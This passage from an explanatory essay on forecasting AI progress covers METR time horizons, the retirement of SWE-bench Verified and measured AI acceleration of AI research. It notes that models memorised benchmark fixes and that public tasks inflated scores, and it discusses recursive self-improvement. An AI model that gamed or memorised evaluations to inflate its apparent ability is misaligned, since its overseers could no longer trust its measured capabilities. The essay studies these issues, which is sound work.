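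LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate in language models. If each piece of text has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer with n pieces stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 1%, that is 37% for 100 pieces and less than 1% for 500. The calculation is the same as for the ten-step task, and it also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. But reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so a model can learn to go back and correct earlier steps.

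Erdil's position is in between. He argues that AI developers already have about as much computing power as the human brain and enough training data for most tasks, but lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found that method with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers had used perhaps 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ by early 2025. Erdil spreads the probability of finding the method evenly over the tenfold increases between those amounts. He expects total computing power to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold increases and gives a roughly 16–20% chance of finding the method by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true chance is probably well above 10%, because companies can make up for a worse method by using more computing power. The even spread reflects ignorance about how much computing the method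 requires, so the result is only a rough starting point.

### What the results of 2026 changed

Pre-training alone now looks less promising than it did in 2023. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointing in February 2025, and its successor, GPT-5, broke the pattern of each new GPT model being about 100 times larger than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from methods applied after pre-training. Larger pre-training runs were still producing better models, though, so companies have reason to continue them.

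The year's results strongly supported the expectation that scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning would keep working. The slowdown that seemed possible in 2025 did not appear in the index, and AI solved most of FrontierMath and many open problems. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is hard to reconcile with the claims that language models can only repeat what was in their training data, or that their errors must accumulate until long arguments fail.

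These successes came mainly in fields where answers are easy to check, where even cautious forecasters expected the method to work. Results elsewhere are weaker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the organization gave six leading models tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of employees. In February, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image and to reason about physical space. These weaknesses fit LeCun's view of what language models lack, which results in mathematics can't refute. A robot that learned ordinary housework by the same methods would be much stronger evidence against his view.

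The year's results did not refute Ord's argument either, because the index does not measure how much computing power a model uses. Scores can therefore keep rising while each answer becomes more expensive. If that is happening, benchmark scores could improve faster than the models companies can afford to offer millions of customers.

The two camps may never agree on who was right, because they can describe the same event differently. Supporters of scaling count reasoning models as a success for scaling, because the models used much more computing power after pre-training. Sceptics point out that the models also needed a training method that had not worked well on language models before, and they count that method as the new idea they had asked for. A forecast depends less on which description is right than on how often such methods appear and how much each one adds. The index covers only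 the years since 2023 and shows one clear change of pace, which is too little to estimate either.

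## Extending a measured trend

Forecasters who want a longer record than Epoch AI's index usually extend the trend in time horizons, which goes back to 2019. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. By April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies were competing over their scores and investors were studying METR's chart for signs of a slowdown.

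### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR times skilled professionals doing it, discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.

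Each AI model then tries each task, usually eight times. AI systems generally fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve of success against task length. In a March note on the method's assumptions, METR (2026) gave the equation, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. METR fits h and β to each model's results. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

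Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, had a 50% time horizon h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. Its curve gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon was only about 70 minutes, so two time horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

In a January note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors listed common misreadings. A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the AI works alone for 12 hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. It also doesn't mean that a company can hand the AI every task shorter than 12 hours, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% time horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

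### How precise the results are

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its tasks and attempts, fits the curve again each time, and publishes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. The table gives the new results for four of them, and the later result for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

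| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

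The last interval is so wide because the collection had no task longer than 30 hours, so few results constrained the upper end of the curve. Small choices in the analysis therefore made a large difference. When METR counted the model's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Those failures had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the same model's time horizon fell to about seven hours.

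According to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. At the time, METR's test set had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours.

These errors matter less for a long trend than for a single model. Time horizons grew from a few seconds in 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is about 15 doublings. If METR's figure for the latest model is twice the true value, one of those doublings is an error. In a trend that covers only one year, the same mistake could account for a third or more of the growth.

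### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some observers soon thought the pace had picked up. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR's larger collection gave doubling times of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024.

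The choice of tasks accounts for part of the change. The old collection gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. The new collection lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it had no fixed rule for choosing them.

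*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. This pace is nearly twice as fast as the one METR found in March 2025, but no faster than its January estimates for models since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have accelerated once, around 2024, and there is little evidence of another acceleration since then.

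Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* mentions a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, and the figure for November was 27 hours. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the implied doubling time of more than eight months is not a reliable measure of the pace.

A doubling in task length may also not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer has equal degrees. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

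The leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, when their time horizons rose from a few minutes to about half an hour, so some of the acceleration on the chart may come from the tasks rather than the models. However, Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time beyond 30 minutes, so the easy stretch can't explain why growth has stayed fast since.

### What a doubling time implies for 2028

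If a time horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H × 2^(m/d)

The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and applies three of METR's doubling times. Full-time work is about 167 hours a month.

| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 330 hours | 3,300 hours |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023, January 2026 estimate) | 220 hours | 1,500 hours |
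| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 98 hours | 320 hours |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast, because the calculation assumes a constant pace. After 13 months, the fastest rate gives two months of work and the slowest gives about two and a half weeks. After 25 months, the fastest gives about 20 months of work and the slowest gives two months, a tenfold gap. Even lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.3 months more than halves the result for December 2028, and that difference is smaller than the gap between METR's old and new collections for the models since 2023.

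An error in the starting point matters less. If the true time horizon in November 2026 was 13.5 hours, every number in the table is twice as high as it should be, and AI reaches each length one doubling time later than projected. On the fastest trend, the delay is 3.6 months.

A steady doubling time is itself an assumption. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon in December 2028 is about 66,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. If each takes 10% longer instead, it is about 1,250 hours. A year of noisy data would not be enough to tell these paths from each other or from a steady trend. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar setting for how doubling times change, and adjusting it moves the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050, according to METR's January note.

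### Tasks that a computer can mark

Tasks that a computer can grade also suit reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating what AI can do in real work, METR would have to build problems that are more realistic than those AI companies use for training. METR acknowledges in its January note that this is hard.

Time horizons are much shorter in some fields other than software. METR applied its method to mathematics and got results similar to those for software, but for tasks in which the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

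In November, METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR saw improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but it has no time horizon for them that could be extended to 2028.

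Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He cites differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR itself had listed. The tasks involve no cooperation, few limit the resources an AI can use, and few have a penalty for mistakes.

Records from inside AI companies support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range, METR's equation gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure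 is about a twelfth of the 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

The 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve flattened and its 50% point moved much further than its 80% point. A curve based on only two success rates is uncertain, particularly when extended down to 16 minutes. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar 80% horizon for OpenAI (16 minutes, after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools) and one of about nine minutes for Google.

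Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times higher than the figure for OpenAI and 41 times higher than Google's, and he argues that the gap is growing. Some of the gap probably exists because METR's testers were skilled but new to each task. Naam acknowledges that specialists may be up to ten times faster. A constant difference in speed changes the level of a trend but not its doubling time.

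Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate used. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's figures hardly changed in seven months, which supports Naam. At 50%, they doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend for models since 2023. The 80% figures are more relevant to a company that wants to hand over work without checking it, while a researcher who can run an agent several times and keep the best result may care more about the 50% figures.

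### Why the measure wears out

Measuring longer time horizons requires longer tasks, and paying skilled people to complete them is expensive. Suppose METR had two people do each of 50 tasks that take 330 hours, the length that the fastest trend reaches in December 2027. The work would take 33,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time skilled work, even if nobody failed. Each task would take a person two months, and at the current pace time horizons would grow by nearly half in that time.

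In January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. In the March note, it found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for this lowered the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

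In spring 2026, the best models could do nearly every task in the old collection at least half the time, and METR said its methods could no longer measure them accurately. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) says "the benchmark ran out". Marcus objected that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He was right about 80%. There is also room at 95%, but METR has too few tasks to measure it well.

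Once investors watch a score, companies have a reason to train for it, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's tasks were public. About 15% of the tasks in the January collection were public in full, and Claude Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributed the result to the model's skill at that type of problem. Even so, those few tasks added almost five hours to a time horizon that people quoted as a measure of AI progress.

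### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how these problems can combine. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives the code and a bug report and has to write a fix, which is checked by running the tests that came with the human fix. Many of the problems were unclear or unfair, so in August 2024 OpenAI paid professional programmers to check them and published 500 that had passed. The best score OpenAI could get at the time was about 33%. By the end of 2025 the record was 80.9%, and almost every company that released a model reported its result.

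In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using the benchmark. It had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably and found that at least 59% had faulty tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that was not in the bug report, so correct fixes failed. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes or the exact wording of the problems, which means the models had seen them in training. The projects are public, and companies train their models on public code.

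About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could reliably reach without remembering the original fixes. A model that remembered a fix, including the name of the function, could also pass the faulty tests, so gains above roughly 84% may reflect memory more than programming skill.

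The AI Digest respondents, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, had therefore predicted a score that a model might not be able to reach without having seen the answers. Anyone who extended a line through the scores from 2024 and 2025 had a similar problem, because the later scores reflected the test's faults as well as the models' skill. This happened only 18 months after the benchmark's release, even though professionals had checked it by hand.

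Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month, software that generates test problems as it runs, and private test sets under strict access rules. These measures would slow leaks of test questions and make it harder to train for a test. They would also make trends harder to follow, because part of any change in scores would come from the new questions, just as part of any change in METR's time horizons comes from new tasks.

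### When to trust a trend line

The main argument for extending trend lines is that they have often predicted better than people who had good reasons to expect something else. In older studies, forecasts that extended a measured trend were right far more often than expert judgement, though the subjects differed. A forecast about time horizons is a more direct example. Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments that more reinforcement learning and larger training runs would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Companies did both, but GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Progress was only somewhat faster than usual.

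One Useful Thing calls the gains "startlingly regular" and counts eight doublings between GPT-4 and April 2026, while companies were changing their training methods, their chips and the way their models use tools. A forecaster who simply extended the trend would have been more accurate than many who studied the details.

But the trend had also sped up. In March 2025, METR's trend, a doubling every seven months, pointed to a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours) in 2030. From 27 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027 at the current pace, and by the middle of 2028 even if it went back to doubling every seven months. The original trend was therefore too slow, although it fitted six years of data well. Early in 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement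 learning made up a large part of spending on computing power. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026, though it could still slow in 2027.

A good fit to past data is thus weak evidence that a trend will last several more years. It helps to know what drives the trend and to track that too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons and computing power have both grown at constant rates since 2019, and that the two rates should be proportional. By their reasoning, if the growth of training compute fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the industry's chip sales are now growing, the doubling time for time horizons would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 6.3, most of the way back to the old trend. A forecaster who accepts this would track chip orders and use the seven-month row of the table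 to see what to expect when they slow.

Tracking computing power doesn't help predict when AI will be able to do tasks it can't yet do, because those tasks have no trend to extend. In robotics, for example, Erdil notes that a straight line through today's poor results might put success decades or even centuries away. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that better software can't set off runaway progress without more computing power. Whether this is true depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

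## When AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so each better model helps them build the next one sooner. If models take over enough of this work, progress could become self-reinforcing, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A forecaster who extends past trends without allowing for this could then predict advances years too late. The size of that error depends on how much AI already speeds up research and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Neither is easy to measure from outside the companies.

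### A simple model of the loop

Let S stand for software quality, the amount of useful work an AI system does on a given set of chips, and I for all the research that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = I^r

The exponent r measures how well research pays off. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles software quality. If r is above 1, quality more than doubles, and if r is below 1, it less than doubles because good ideas are getting harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research in a month. In suitable units,

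dI/dt = S = I^r

For S to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI doing it works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
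|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If the first began in December 2026, the tenth would end in early 2030 with r = 1.2, at the end of 2031 with r = 1, and in spring 2039 with r = 0.8. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into 55 months. No real system can double infinitely many times, so the formula must leave out something that would eventually slow the doublings.

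Nobody has observed r when AI does the research. Researchers infer it from history by comparing the growth of research effort in a field with the growth in software efficiency. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 in several other fields. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With a six-month first doubling, ten doublings take 15 months at the top of that range and about 9,000 years at the bottom. The 9,000-year figure is not a realistic forecast, since people and new chips would keep improving AI without any loop, but it shows how wide a range of outcomes the historical estimates allow. The estimates are also hard to make because computing power grew in the same years as research effort, and analysts can't easily tell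 which of the two produced the gains.

The formula leaves out the computing power that experiments use. AI can propose a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but a company may have enough chips to test only ten. Suppose that, with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI research effort raises the pace of research by a factor of only √2. The rate becomes dI/dt = √S, and ten doublings with r = 1.2 take about 17 years instead of three. Each doubling would take less time than the last only if r were above 2. But companies keep buying chips, and better software lets the same chips run more experiments.

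A company also benefits fully from a better method only after training a new model. A large training run lasts months, so doubling every two months would be hard to achieve. When the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its own, more elaborate model in August 2026, the estimated chance of very fast progress fell. Finally, the formula applies once AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still direct most of it, which weakens the loop.

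### Trials, surveys and lines of code

The best controlled evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research concerns programming, which is only part of that research. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

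The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. It also tested people on code they knew unusually well, using tools that companies have since replaced several times. Its most durable finding is that skilled people thought the tools sped them up when they had slowed them down.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up rather than slowing them down. The estimates ranged from about 4% to 20%, and METR thought them too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join an experiment that required working without it. A randomised trial needs a group that works without the tool, and that group gets harder to recruit as the tool improves.

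Companies can instead ask their own staff. In April 2026, Anthropic employees reported on average that AI made them four times as productive at coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if a gain of that size applied to all their work, AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and while thinking. The paper considers this very unlikely. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

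In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce a 12-fold gain only to eightfold, still far above any estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Other causes probably explain most of the remaining gap. People may count work they would never have done without AI, and a researcher who finishes the code in an hour may still wait a week for the experiment.

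Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that even so, AI coding tools alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The argument uses something like a standard economics formula, in which output is the product of several inputs, each raised to a power. If the power for code is one-third, eight times as much code means 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. But Kwa assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line from before 2025, and AI may well use more lines for the same job. Other researchers at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

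### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most influential measurement is of how fast the models improve, rather than of individual productivity. Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

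METR itself judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a pace 1.3 times or three times as fast would not be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. The same calculation with METR's lower and upper figures gives 1.2 and 2.6.

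Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. METR also treated the 12-fold staff figure as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

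Public data give a less dramatic picture. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's leading model in September 2026 was almost exactly on the trend that began in 2024, and METR's time horizons show little sign of a second acceleration since then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's estimate from released models was 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding unreleased ones. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. They may be an early view of the public trend in 2027, but three models are not much evidence for a lasting change of slope.

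Few forecasters had expected even a doubling. According to thezvi, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specialists and superforecasters thought it unlikely that progress would run at three times its earlier pace for two years. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were already moving three times as fast as before, but its baseline differs from the study's, and nobody knows whether any company can sustain that pace.

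Other companies describe the same loop without publishing comparable measurements. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field. Companies competing for investors have reasons to make such statements whether or not the effect is large.

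### Evidence the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts and listed the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR reports that even with the full data, its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of it.

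Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but it gives companies a reason to withhold almost any good evidence on this question, especially evidence that explains the speed-up precisely.

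The company's public account was incomplete in another way. Its published risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. Using one of the indicators in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording therefore understated the company's progress rather than exaggerating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

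METR depends on AI companies for access to their models. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies let it use the models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic under this arrangement, and that one sceptic of runaway progress said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

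This secrecy creates uncertainty that better statistics can't remove. Some of the 2027 outcome may already be visible in internal results from the autumn of 2026. Two equally skilled forecasters can disagree because one has seen those results or trusts someone who has.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has built a model that turns evidence on the research speed-up into dates. The model combines training compute and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding and has better "research taste", meaning judgement about which experiments are worth running. Human and AI coding, research taste and the computing power available for experiments determine how fast the software improves. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop repeats. Each forecaster in the group supplies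 a range for every input, and the model turns these into a range of dates.

A simplified version that the group published in August 2026 needs only three inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers entirely when the speed-up reached 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AI could replace programmers in May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date moves to May 2029. With Kokotajlo's starting point and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is November 2027. METR's attempt to repeat its trial gave a speed-up of at most 1.2 and staff surveys gave 4, so the choice of evidence can move the result by more than a year.

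The group's dates moved later, then earlier. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the method behind *AI 2027* in *Timelines Forecast*, where every forecast gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders by 2027. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates came from Kokotajlo, whose median was close to them when the group began writing. Lifland expected superhuman coders only in about 2030, and lengthened the forecast in May 2025 in response to feedback.

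The largest change came in December, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had, mainly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. The new version assumed that AI able to do only part of the work would speed up research less, so full automation took longer to reach.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
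|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Substantial chance by 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation | Median three to five years later than the April model's |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo), median about 2030 (Lifland) |
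| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (whole group) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought the dates forward by more than a year, and the August update hardly changed them. METR's report then indicated that AI was speeding up research by about 1.7 times while people still directed most of the work, which contradicted the assumption behind the December delay. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. An earlier comparison of *AI 2027* with events had shown progress running behind the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues calculated that the research speed-up was now five months ahead of it.

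They forecast from the new figure in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but adding a lower estimate of the speed-up for May 2026 made it later.

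Agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic, and several use METR's single estimate. Keeping only the matching runs also assumes that the estimate is right and that the model's least likely runs describe the world well. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

A surprising measurement should change a forecast, but how much depends on how far the forecaster already trusted the model. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thinks a study like METR's would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, they should put the chance at 0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%. Someone who distrusted the model and started at 20% should move to 67%. The group moved nearly all the way to METR's figure, which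 makes sense only if they trusted it far more than their own earlier work.

thezvi makes the opposite criticism, that people who moved sharply in November had ignored what the companies had been reporting for months. In September, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5. On that view the November revision corrected an old mistake and was not a response to much news.

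### Gradual, rapid or held back

People who expect gradual acceleration can point out that AI has so far sped up research mainly by helping people, and that METR found fully autonomous contributions were still minor. McCandlish reads METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. If AI speeds up one stage of research, the slower stages limit the overall pace, and companies need time to reorganise around each new tool. At twice the old pace or somewhat more, AI would still make five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the middle of 2029, but governments and companies could watch it happen. This view fits a value of r near 1. It is harder to reconcile with the speed of the recent change, because the pace doubled within about a year and METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

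The case for rapid acceleration starts from the same fact. If AI doubled the pace of progress while it was mostly an assistant, its effect should be much larger when it can run whole projects, because a company can start thousands of copies but can't hire thousands of leading researchers. METR found no significant limit on ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress within 12 months. Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The argument assumes that r stays high enough for each step to speed up the next, and that research taste improves as steadily as coding has. METR also warned that its understanding of the limits had changed several times during the study, and Anthropic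 removed that part of the analysis from the public version.

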